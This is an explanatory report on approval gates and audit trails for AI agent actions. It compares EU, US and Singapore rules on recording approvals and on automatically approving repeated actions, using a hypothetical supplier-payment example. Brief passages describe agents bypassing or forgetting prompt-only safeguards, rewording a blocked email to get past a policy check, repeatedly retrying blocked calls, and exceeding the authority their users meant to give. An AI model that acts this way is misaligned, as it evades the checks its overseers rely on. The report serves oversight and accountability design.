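# Audit trails for approved AI agent actions, and whether repeated identical actions may be approved automatically

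## Agents, approvals and audit trails: the background

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to plan steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools. An agent can pay an invoice, for example, whereas a chatbot can only answer questions about it. Organisations that use agents for such work often require a person to approve some of the actions first. This approval can stop a mistake before it happens, and it matters again months later, when a supervisor, a court or a customer asks who authorised the action. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets an outsider answer that question.

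In a hypothetical example, a bank runs an agent that prepares payments to its suppliers. One Monday the agent requests the release of 480 euros to Northgate Supplies, an office goods firm. Helen Brandt, an employee in the payments department, reads and approves the request, and the money goes out. The agent makes the same request, for the same supplier and amount, the next Monday and most weeks after that.

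### How a tool call passes through an approval gate

To move the 480 euros, the model inside the agent produces a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run one named operation with given arguments, such as "release payment" with a payee and a sum. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, the model emits a structured request, other code, rather than the model, runs the operation, and the result goes back to the model for its next step.

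Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call the software around the model the harness. The harness manages the credentials, determines which tools the model can use, keeps the traces, and sets the conditions under which a proposal changes anything in the outside world. A control that exists only in the model's instructions is therefore weak. If the bank writes "always ask before paying" into the prompt, the instruction affects only what the model proposes. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, its coding agent, the software enforces the permission rules whatever the model has been told. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, advises organisations in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to enforce human approval through the system where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a safeguard that exists only in its prompt.

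The approval gate is the point in the harness where a tool call waits until a rule, a program or a person allows or refuses it. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, the documentation for a beta feature of a software development platform, describes a simple one. GitLab groups tools by whether they read, write or delete, and an administrator gives each tool one of three settings. Under Always Allow, the call runs without prompting the user. Under Always Deny, GitLab hides the tool from the agent. Under Always Ask, execution pauses and the user gets a card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it. After a rejection, the agent may stop or try another way to reach the same goal.

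Approval gates also need defaults for unplanned cases. When GitLab's service persistently fails to read its rules, the agent receives no tools. However, a tool with no rule at any level defaults to Always Allow. IMDA instead recommends refusing new actions by default when no approval policy covers them.

More elaborate gates run a call through several checks in a fixed order, and the order determines whether a person ever sees it. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a call goes first through any custom check the developer has written, then through the rules that forbid calls, the rules that require asking, the session's general mode, and the rules that allow calls. If none of these settles the call, it goes to a function that the developer can use to ask a person. Anthropic warns that a call approved at an earlier step skips this function and any check the developer placed there.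 At the bank, one allow rule for the payment tool could mean that Brandt never saw a request, even though the bank had built her an approval screen.

The software described in LangChain's *human in the loop* saves the state of the run when it pauses for a person's decision, so that the agent can resume afterward. The person can approve the action, reject it with feedback, or edit it before it runs. If Brandt corrects a payment from 480 euros to 408 and then approves it, the payment made differs from the one the agent proposed, and a record of only one of them would be misleading.

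Shared technical standards require very little of this. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not require any particular way for users to interact with tools. Whoever configures the gate decides whether a payment waits for Brandt.

### Before, during and after the act

Brandt decides whether to approve a payment before the money moves. The bank could also watch the agent while it works and halt it when something looks odd, or let the agent pay and check the payments afterwards. These arrangements differ in what they can prevent.

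Approval before the act can stop a particular payment, provided the checkpoint really does come first. A checkpoint that appears after the payment or the sent message, as Shi and DiFranzo put it, "records consent too late". The price is attention. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, and people who answer many similar requests tend to look less closely at each, a decline known as approval fatigue. Its framework accordingly sets out four degrees of human involvement:

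- a person reviews and approves every action;
- the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment;
- the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount;
- a person observes, and someone may audit the actions later.

Under the second arrangement, the Northgate request waits for Brandt. Under the third, the 480-euro request might well fall below the threshold and go through without waiting.

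Monitoring an agent while it runs can reveal patterns that no single request shows, such as forty payments in a minute. IMDA suggests alerts for events such as repeated failed tool calls, statistical methods that flag unusual sequences of actions, and agents that watch other agents. It also concedes that agents can act too fast for anyone to detect and stop an unauthorised action before it does harm.

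Review after the fact suits reversible actions. Dayos, an automation company whose practice IMDA describes, sorts its internal IT requests roughly this way. About 60 per cent are minor and fully reversible, such as password resets. The agent resolves these with the user, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before anything runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which includes production deployments and security changes. A supplier payment fits poorly in the first group because IMDA lists payments as examples of irreversible actions, along with permanent deletion and sent communications.

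Later review also depends on what was recorded at the time. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, point out that an investigator cannot add fields that the system never captured, or strengthen the integrity of a record after the fact. A gate is a good place to capture these fields because it can observe a call and write the record in one step. The paper reports measurements from Aegis, a gate that allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer, and signs a record of what happened. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. The gate's software therefore adds very little delay, but reviewing the calls it holds takes a person's time.

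Outsiders can seldom tell where such checkpoints sit. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers, manuals and governance documents about agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of them, but the placement of checkpoints was clearly visible in only 6. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and a system may have controls that its makers never published, so the count does not measure how many systems lack a checkpoint.

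### What makes a deployment regulated

A deployment is regulated when a law or supervisory authority can require proof of who authorised an action, and when missing proof can bring a separate penalty. Any company might want to know who approved a payment, even if its deployment is unregulated.

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) deployed agents to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product, and describe the experience in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*. According to the paper, audit logging outside regulated fields serves debugging and incident response, but in consumer finance a firm has a legal duty to be able to reconstruct its decisions, and can breach that duty without any security incident. Internal audit found that the agents' tool calls had been logged but nobody could trace them to the cases in which they were made, which was among the most consequential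 failures in the deployment. The equivalent at the bank would be a file showing that Brandt approved something at 10:14 and another showing that 480 euros left at 10:15, with nothing to connect the two. This is one deployment, described by people who worked on it, so it shows that a firm can log diligently and still have no proof, but not how common the fault is.

Supervisors have noticed similar difficulties. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, which oversees broker-dealers in the United States, lists several risks. They include agents that act without human approval, agents that exceed the authority their user meant to give, and chains of steps so complicated that the outcome is hard to trace. The article creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing rules are meant to be technology-neutral and still apply to firms that use agents.

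Such demands rest on a notion of accountability that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) takes from earlier scholarship. It requires identifiable actors, a body that can question them, possible consequences, and records that make the actions and their justifications traceable. Unlike the bank and Brandt, the agent cannot answer to a supervisor in this sense, so a record that ends with "the agent released the payment" does not identify anyone who could be held responsible.

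### Operational logs and audit trails

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that the logs nearly all software keeps should not be treated as an audit trail. Developers use logs to find faults. Log entries have a loose format and exist only where a programmer chose to write them, with no guarantee that the set is complete or unaltered. An auditor, regulator or investigator needs records that show what the system did and under whose authority, perhaps years later and with some of the evidence missing. Tallam therefore wants every record to have the same fields, every decision to produce a record, any alteration to be detectable, and the surviving records to narrow down what could have happened when others are lost.

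That is a stricter standard than the official definitions. The glossary entry *audit trail* from NIST, the US standards institute, lists several, most of which describe a chronological record that lets someone reconstruct the activities around an operation from start to result. None of them mentions authority, whereas the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues describe lets an organisation reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. They focus more on the development and release of a model than on its individual tool calls, but for an approved payment the authorisation is what is in dispute. They also observe that approvals are often scattered across configuration files, software tools and email threads, which makes a coherent timeline hard to assemble.

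An operational log of the Northgate payment might contain the time of the call, the name of the tool, a success code and a duration of 212 milliseconds. An engineer could use such a log to find out why a payment had failed. An auditor could tell from it that the payment happened, but not whether the bank's rules required a person to approve it or whether Brandt had the authority to do so. For this reason, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, treats the human decision as evidence in its own right. The design can carry audit records over the same channels as ordinary monitoring logs, but the two differ in the guarantees about who can read them, how long they last and whether anyone can change them unnoticed.

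Nian and colleagues state this point precisely. When a rule such as "this tool requires prior user approval" is tested against the record, the result is that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record does not allow a decision. If the rule depends on a certain field, and none of the recorded steps that could settle the matter contains it, the record never allows a decision. Logging more events without that field does not help.

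An audit record can be accurate and still mislead. In one example, an agent reads customer data and drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the record contains only the data query and the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the email was an ordinary message or a successful attempt to get round the policy. The trail should therefore include refusals and retries as well as the action that finally ran.

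### The two questions in the Northgate case

Suppose a supervisor picks out the first Northgate payment two years later. The bank must be able to show from its records whether the payment required approval under the rules in force when it was made, who approved it, and that the approval covered only this payment.

The second request to pay Northgate may be for a new delivery, or it may duplicate an invoice the bank has already paid, and the text of the tool call could be identical in both cases. It is therefore unclear whether a person needs to approve the payment, even though Brandt has already approved 480 euros for Northgate and an identical request seems to call for the same decision.

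Some everyday software already lets users approve repeated actions in advance. When Claude Code wants to run a program's tests with the command "npm test", the approval prompt shown in Anthropic's documentation includes the option "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any further text, so the saved rule covers more than the command on the screen, and it also applies to later sessions in the same project. A similar button on Brandt's screen would create a standing approval, one human decision that allows later matching actions without a new request. The bank would then have to decide whether her approval covered other sums, how long it lasted, and what to record for the tenth payment, which nobody had reviewed.

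## What laws and regulators require

The law partly determines whether the bank may offer Brandt such a button, but few legal texts address the matter directly. Legislators and regulators wrote most of the relevant rules for human employees and conventional software. The rules govern how firms keep records, who signs them and which decisions a machine may take alone. A law that requires detailed logs of an agent's payments can still let the agent pay without anyone's approval, because keeping records and obtaining approval are separate duties.

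### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) reproduces in full, requires logging and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, or because it is part of a product that safety law already covers. The National Law Review mentions employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses, and medical devices and machinery among the products. The duties fall on providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, and on deployers, the organisations that use it in their work.

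These duties probably would not apply to the agent that pays Northgate, because paying an office supplier is not on the list of high-risk uses. They would apply to an agent at the same bank that assessed whether consumers could repay a loan.

Article 12 of the Act sets the rule on logs, and the European Commission reproduces it on the *Article 12* page of its online guide. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, to follow the system after it goes on the market, and to monitor it in use. For most systems, Article 12 does not specify these events further, and it does not mention approvals. The provider of the credit agent therefore has to work out whether the system must log that a loan officer accepted the recommendation.

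Article 12(3) sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The article does not require other high-risk systems to record who verified a result.

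*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that the usual technical logs are insufficient for compliance where people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. According to the paper, these logs typically cover inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. The Act's wording gives this reading some support, since a deployer can hardly monitor an approval step that leaves no trace. But the Act explicitly requires the human verifier to be identified for only one kind of system, which makes it harder to read the same duty into the general rule.

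Article 14 requires human oversight but does not generally require a person to approve each act. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. How far the measures go depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A bank could comply by having a person watch the credit agent's decisions, with the power to halt the agent, if that level of oversight suits the risk.

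Remote biometric identification is again the exception, the one use for which the Act requires human confirmation of every case. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. Article 12(3) requires the log to identify the people who verified the match.

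Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to each keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires. Six months is short for proving an approval. A supervisor who asked about a credit decision two years later might find that the logs had been lawfully deleted, unless the system's purpose or another law called for longer storage. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

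None of these duties applies yet. The Act began to apply in general on 2 August 2026, a date that the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes did not change, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU published the amending law on 24 July 2026 and it entered into force three days later. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment or access to essential services, now have until 2 December 2027, and systems embedded in regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists both dates for the logging rule. Until then, an EU bank has to look to other law to find out what its credit agent must record.

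### Data protection and meaningful human involvement

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, if they operate in the EU or deal with people there in certain ways. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision, such as a loan refusal, that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

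In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities explained when human involvement takes a decision out of the "solely automated" category. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies whatever the system produces, without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The authorities also advise organisations, when assessing the risks of the processing, to record how far people are involved in the decision and at what stage.

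The EU's Court of Justice took a similarly broad view in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that lenders used when deciding on loans. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it, even though the lender formally made the choice. A process can therefore still count as automated decision-making when a human takes the final step.

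Suppose a loan officer at the bank approves one refusal and ticks a box to refuse every later applicant with a similar score. Nobody would look at the later applicants' data, so the officer could hardly count as meaningfully involved in their cases. Those later refusals would be solely automated, and the bank would need one of the three exceptions. Article 22 does not apply to the Northgate payment, because the article protects natural persons and the payment involves no decision about one.

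The GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating compliance, so a bank that claims a loan officer reviewed a refusal needs some evidence of the review. The regulation does not prescribe a log for Article 22 decisions, a field for the reviewer's name, or a fixed retention period. The bank may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, which also limits how much an audit trail may hold about applicants.

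### Securities firms in the United States

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the records of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Rule 17a-3, in eCFR's *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, lists the records a firm must make. For each customer order to buy or sell a security, the firm must record the terms, the times of receipt and entry, and the price. It must also identify any employee or other associated person responsible for the account, and any other person who entered or accepted the order for the customer. If the order system has no room for that other person's name, the firm must be able to produce a separate record with it. The order record must also show whether the firm placed the order at its own discretion.

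These requirements come close to identifying who approved an order, but the person responsible for an account may never have seen that order. Rule 17a-3 has no entry for a supervisor who allowed an agent's request, or for an agent that placed the order without asking for approval.

Rule 17a-4, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, determines how long the records last. Had a US broker-dealer made the Northgate payment, several periods would apply to the surrounding paperwork:

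- six years for the daily record of cash paid out;
- three years for the supplier's bill;
- three years for order records and for evidence that someone had received discretionary authority over an account;
- three years after the firm stops using them, for its supervisory manuals, including every revision.

The last of these periods matters for the supervisor's first question in the Northgate case. The supervisor can learn what happened from an old payment record, but needs the manual in force that day to tell whether a person had to approve the payment.

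The SEC also regulates how firms store electronic records. Firms once had to keep them exclusively in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022), a chart comparing the old and new rules, describes an alternative the SEC has since added. A firm may use a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, with the identity of the individual who made it "if applicable". The trail must make it possible to recreate the original record. SEC staff (2023) said that firms could use this option from 3 January 2023.

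In Rule 17a-4, "audit trail" means the history of a stored file, which is narrower than its meaning in a dispute over authority. Such a trail would show that someone had altered the Northgate entry in March, but it would not show whether Brandt had approved the payment in January unless the firm had recorded her approval.

FINRA's supervision rules govern whether a person must approve an action. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, summarises Rule 3110 as requiring a reasonably designed supervisory system that fits the firm's business. The rule itself also requires a registered principal, a qualified supervisor, to review the firm's securities transactions and leave written evidence of the review. FINRA lets firms use a risk-based system for this, so the principal need not examine every transaction in detail. The rule therefore allows some automation, but the firm must be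 able to show that its choice of what to review was reasonable.

FINRA's report of 9 December 2025 was its first to discuss the risks of agents, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise (*FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). FINRA suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to place a human in the loop, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict them. For generative AI in general, it mentioned storing prompts and outputs and tracking which version of a model was in use and when. It left firms to decide which actions a person should approve. DLA Piper (2025), also a law firm, interprets FINRA's cautious wording as an expectation of at least some human oversight, adjusted quality testing, or both. Even under that interpretation, a firm could rely on testing where it did not use approvals.

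A month later, in a post of 27 January, Ruppert described what FINRA's staff had heard from its members, as InvestmentNews reported in *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). The industry was beginning to explore several types of agent, including some that execute trades and others that run business workflows across several systems with minimal human intervention.

FINRA has since become more specific in its 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026 and described by Almazora (2026) in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. A quarter of member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The report's suggested practices for agents include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or account changes. If a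 firm followed the last suggestion, its agent could not release payments, so the firm would have no use for a button like Brandt's. These practices are suggestions, and Rule 3110 has not changed, but an examiner who finds an agent paying bills under a standing approval may well ask why the firm departed from them.

### Medicines and health data

Part 11 of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations has the most exact rules on what an approval must look like. eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) gives the current text. Part 11 applies to organisations that keep electronic records under FDA rules or submit them to the agency, such as drug manufacturers and clinical trial sponsors.

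A signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of the signature, and its meaning, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Requiring the meaning is unusual among these regimes. Without it, the name "H. Brandt" beside a payment could mean that she approved it, read it or typed it in. The signature must be linked to its record so that nobody can move it to another record by ordinary means. Only one individual may use each signature, and the organisation must verify that person's identity beforehand.

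Part 11 also requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of operator entries and actions that create, change or delete records. A change must not obscure the information recorded earlier. The organisation must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself, a period set by whichever FDA rule requires the record. Drug manufacturers, for example, must keep batch records for at least one year after the batch's expiry date. IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a software vendor's guide, notes that the FDA uses discretion in enforcing certain provisions on validation, audit trails, retention and copying. The underlying FDA rules remain fully enforceable.

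The underlying rules, not Part 11, also determine which acts need approval. For example, a manufacturer's quality control unit must review and approve the production records of every drug batch before releasing the batch. If an agent prepared those records, a standing approval could not easily replace the review, since each batch has its own records and software cannot use a person's signature. Part 11 simplifies signing when one person signs several records in a single session, but that person must still sign each one.

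Hospitals and health insurers work under a looser rule. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US law on health data, binds health plans, most healthcare providers, claims clearinghouses and the contractors that handle data for them. Its standard on audit controls requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems with electronic health information. The standard does not list which events to record or mention approvals. The rule also requires a unique name or number for each user. If an agent worked under a nurse's login, the log would name the nurse as the person who opened each file.

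HIPAA's six-year retention period covers the documentation that the Security Rule requires, such as policies and certain records of actions and assessments. The rule sets no separate period for raw activity logs. It also does not require a person to approve each access or change, so a hospital decides which of an agent's actions need a clinician's consent.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's framework is the only text in this comparison that a regulator wrote specifically for agents. It is not binding, and *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes it as guidance. Version 1.5 of the framework appeared on 20 May 2026, with an update on 5 June.

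IMDA recommends approval checkpoints for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making final decisions in healthcare; irreversible actions, such as payments; atypical behaviour, such as an agent accessing a database outside the scope of its work; and actions for which a user has set a limit, such as purchases above a certain sum. For high-risk actions, organisations can require approvers to write down a reason before allowing or refusing them. IMDA also advises organisations to check regularly whether approvers still review requests properly, because it considers over-trust and fatigue likely.

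Under the framework, each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The organisation should record whether the agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular user, and should clearly record any delegation of authority. Users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Logs of failures should be impossible to delete. The framework sets no retention period and does not require the log to name the approver of each action, although a clear record of delegation would be of little use without a name.

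IMDA treats approving each action separately as one acceptable design among others. It advises that an agent's authority should generally be narrow, non-transferable and limited to a time or a session. In two of its case studies, one human decision covers many actions. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company, the human resources director authorises a payroll agent before each monthly cycle. The authorisation specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the total transfer, and the system blocks anything outside those limits.

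The other example is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. A user's approval for editing files lasts for one session, while approval for running shell commands (text instructions to the computer) is permanent for that project or command. If a later command looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can require fresh approval even if the command resembles one the user has already allowed. Permanent approval fits poorly with IMDA's own advice about time limits. Terminal 3's monthly authorisation, which concerns payments, is much closer to that advice.

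### The regimes compared

The table lists the main requirements. "Approver" means the person who allowed a particular action, not someone generally responsible for an account or system.

| Regime | Whom it binds | What they must record | Must the record name the approver? | Retention | Must a person approve each act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Events relevant to risks, market monitoring and operation | Only for remote biometric identification | At least six months | Only before acting on a remote biometric match, with exceptions |
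| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | No set list, but they must be able to show compliance | No express rule | No fixed period | For decisions with legal or similar effects on a person, unless an exception applies |
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | Broker-dealers | Orders, cash movements, accounts, procedures and other business records | No general rule; order records identify the responsible person and whoever entered the order | Mostly three or six years | No |
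| FINRA Rule 3110 | Broker-dealers that are FINRA members | Written evidence of a principal's review | The evidence concerns the reviewer, who need not have approved in advance | SEC periods | No; risk-based review is possible |
| FDA Part 11 | Organisations with electronic records under FDA rules | Creation, change and deletion of records | Yes, with time and meaning, if the approval is a signature | As long as the underlying record | Depends on the underlying FDA rule |
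| HIPAA Security Rule | Health plans, most providers, clearinghouses and their contractors | Activity in systems with electronic health information | No | Six years for required documentation; no separate period for logs | No |
| IMDA framework | Nobody; it is voluntary | Agent actions, identities and delegations | No express rule | No fixed period | At significant checkpoints, such as payments |

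The law limits automatic approval of repeated actions most firmly where each action affects a different person or product, and it treats each as a separate decision even when the requests look alike. Where the AI Act's full rule applies, two people must confirm every remote biometric match, however similar it is to the last one. Under the GDPR, a loan officer's approval of one application does not count as meaningful involvement in the next applicant's case, although a bank may automate the decision if an exception covers it. FDA rules likewise require approval of each batch in a drug factory, so approval of one batch does not cover the next.

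The AI Act's general oversight rule, the SEC's recordkeeping rules, FINRA's Rule 3110 and HIPAA neither forbid standing approvals nor set terms for accepting them. A firm that uses one has to justify it under broad standards such as effective oversight or reasonable supervision. IMDA comes closer to accepting standing approvals, advising that they be limited in scope and duration, while FINRA's 2027 suggestions lean against them for payments. Neither text is binding, so they don't settle whether a standing approval is acceptable, but they do indicate what a supervisor may ask.

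No regime in the table would oblige Brandt to approve every weekly payment of 480 euros. Any such obligation would more likely come from the bank's own payment procedures. If those procedures require a person to approve each supplier payment, using the button on Brandt's screen would breach them from the second Monday onward, and the bank would have to amend them before switching the button on. It would also have to keep the old version, because the first Northgate payment took place under it.

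## What an approval record must contain

When the supervisor asks about the first Northgate payment two years later, the bank's record has to establish:

- whether the payment needed approval, and under which version of which rule;
- who made the decision, and what authority that person had on that day;
- what the approver saw before deciding;
- what the approver allowed, and whether the same payment went out.

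The approval record is the part of the audit trail that links the request, the rule that governed it, the decision, whoever made the decision, and the action that followed. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) lists four kinds of record as the minimum for an agent: changes in its state, its activities, decisions and escalations, and interactions with people. A bank could easily keep all four without linking them and, like the consumer credit firm, be unable to trace its logged tool calls to a case.

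### Why every action needs a logged rule check

If the bank recorded only its approvals, and the supervisor found a payment without one, the supervisor could not tell whether the approval was missing or had never been necessary. The rules might not have required approval for such a small sum, the agent might have reached the payment system by a route that bypassed the approval gate, or the software might have lost the entry. The bank's records would look the same in all three cases.

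The record should include the rule check for every action, including those that need no approval. The entry for a small payment then names the rule that exempted it, and a payment without an entry is a fault that the bank has to explain. A payment that bypassed the check leaves no entry, but the bank can find it by comparing the record with its account statements.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes Oathpost, a gate that allows each tool call, denies it or requires a person's approval. Oathpost stores a record of the decision before it answers the agent's software. If it cannot store the record, it returns an error instead of a decision. Each record contains the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and a unique operation ID that links the record to the request.

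Rule results need a value besides pass and fail for rules that could not be checked. Oathpost keeps running totals, such as the number of recent calls, in a separate store. For some roles it still makes decisions when that store is down, and it then marks the affected rules as "not evaluated" rather than passed. At the bank, if the gate could not check a daily spending limit, the record should not show that the payment was within it. Oathpost also has an observing mode, in which a call runs even if the policy would deny it. The record then gives "deny" as the policy's decision and "allow" as the decision that took effect. If the record had only one decision field, a reader would either miss the breach or believe the gate had stopped the call.

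The supervisor can use the policy version to find the old procedures that the bank has kept. *AGENTSAFE*, a governance framework for agents proposed by Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), gives each policy a version and logs it so that an auditor can examine the policy's logic afterwards.

Sometimes a language model performs the rule check. Cheng and colleagues show a sample log from an email agent whose settings require approval "after email is generated". A model reads the agent's progress records and judges whether that condition holds. The log contains the verdict, "true", and the reason, which cites an entry made at 08:24:37. The sample illustrates a design and does not come from a production system. A fixed rule gives the same result when anyone applies it to the stored request again, but to re-examine a model's verdict, an auditor also needs to know which model gave it and what text the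 model read.

### Five linked events

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that handles each call in a fixed order: the agent's proposal, a snapshot of the relevant data, admission under the rules, dispatch to the tool, the effect outside the system, and the outcome. An approval record can list five events in much the same order: request, rule check, decision, execution and outcome.

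All five need some of the same fields. Ojewale and colleagues propose a schema that gives each event an ID, a time, a system, an actor and a type, along with IDs for the model, dataset and deployment, and fields that protect the event against alteration. They designed it mainly for the life cycle of a model, so a record of individual payments also needs the operation ID, which stays the same from request to outcome. The deployment ID is worth keeping because the supervisor can use it to find out which model, instructions and settings the agent was using that Monday.

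The request event records the agent's identity, the person or department it was acting for, the tool and the exact arguments. Names in the arguments often refer to something else that software must look up. For a payment to "Northgate Supplies", for example, the bank's software looks up the account number that will receive the money. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, addresses this by having the system save a snapshot when a call reaches an approval gate. The snapshot contains the tool's name, its parameters, the items those parameters refer to, and an assessment of the risk. After approval, the system resumes from the snapshot, so the agent cannot change the parameters while waiting for approval.

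The rule check comes next, with the policy version, each rule's result, the overall result and the state of the data the overall result depended on. If the call needs no approval, the execution is recorded next.

The decision event has the most fields. Ojewale and colleagues list the decision's owner, the reason, the items it covers, any constraints, and references to supporting documents such as a risk assessment. They also distinguish approvals from waivers, which permit a departure from a standard control within a stated time or scope. If one of a payment's two required approvers were ill and a manager at the bank released the payment without the second approval, recording this as an approval would hide the exception.

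The decision event should also record the approver's authority, because a staff directory normally shows only current roles. Brandt may have changed departments by the time the supervisor calls. The record should hold her role and payment limit at the time of the decision, and a reference to the document that granted them.

Proving that Brandt herself decided is harder. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an outsider should be able to verify an approval with the approver's public key, a published number that can confirm a digital signature but cannot create one. The paper examines ten software environments for running agents and reports that none of them produces such a record. Without one, the entry "approved by H. Brandt" is the bank's statement about its employee. It may well be true, but the supervisor has to trust the bank's login system and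 whoever administers it.

What Brandt saw may differ from what she signed. Khan and colleagues want a standard review screen that shows the action, its rationale and its projected effects. Kodathala and colleagues want trusted software to generate everything on the screen from the call itself, except for one region, marked as untrusted, for the agent's own explanation. They also want different calls to look different. The record can then hold the displayed values and the version of the screen. A digital signature does not prove what the approver saw, because the signing device does not display the content it signs. The claim that Brandt saw "480 euros" therefore depends on trusting the software that drew her screen.

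Execution needs its own event because a decision to allow a call does not show that the call ran. When Shaw disrupted Oathpost and the systems it depends on, the gate recorded 287 decisions that never reached the software that had asked for them, and another 4,548 that arrived after its two-second deadline. That was 3.6 per cent of all decisions. If the software was set to refuse calls without a timely answer, the call did not run, even where the record contained an "allow". Shaw ran the tests on one laptop and introduced the faults on purpose, so the percentage does not predict how often this happens in ordinary use. The gap is unavoidable because a connection can always fail after the gate has stored its decision and before the answer arrives. The software that sends the call to the tool should therefore produce the execution event, stating when the call went out, with which arguments and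 under which approval.

The outcome event records the result that the outside system reported, with that system's reference number. The result needs a third possible value besides success and failure, because if the connection breaks during a payment, the bank may not know whether the money has left. Sankar and colleagues allow the value "unknown". LeanGuard reserves a single-use operation before it calls the tool and keeps the reservation while the outcome is unknown, so that the agent does not automatically try again and pay twice.

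Khan and colleagues propose joining such events into a graph that connects prompts, plans, tool calls, outcomes and each human decision to approve, modify or deny. They include a plan for testing the framework but report no results. The five events with a common operation ID are a simpler version of the same idea and are probably sufficient for one supplier payment.

### Refusals, silence, edits and delegation

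A refused request has no execution event, but the bank still needs a record of it. *Agent-First Tool API* returns the refusal to the agent together with the approver's reason. The reason helps later readers and can change what the agent does next. In tests of LeanGuard on customer service tasks, a small model called Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions when it was told only that a call had not run. When it also received the failed rule and a hint, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. These refusals came from rules rather than people, but an agent could respond to Brandt's refusal in the same way. Each new attempt should have its own operation ID and a reference to the request it replaces, so that the retries stay visible.

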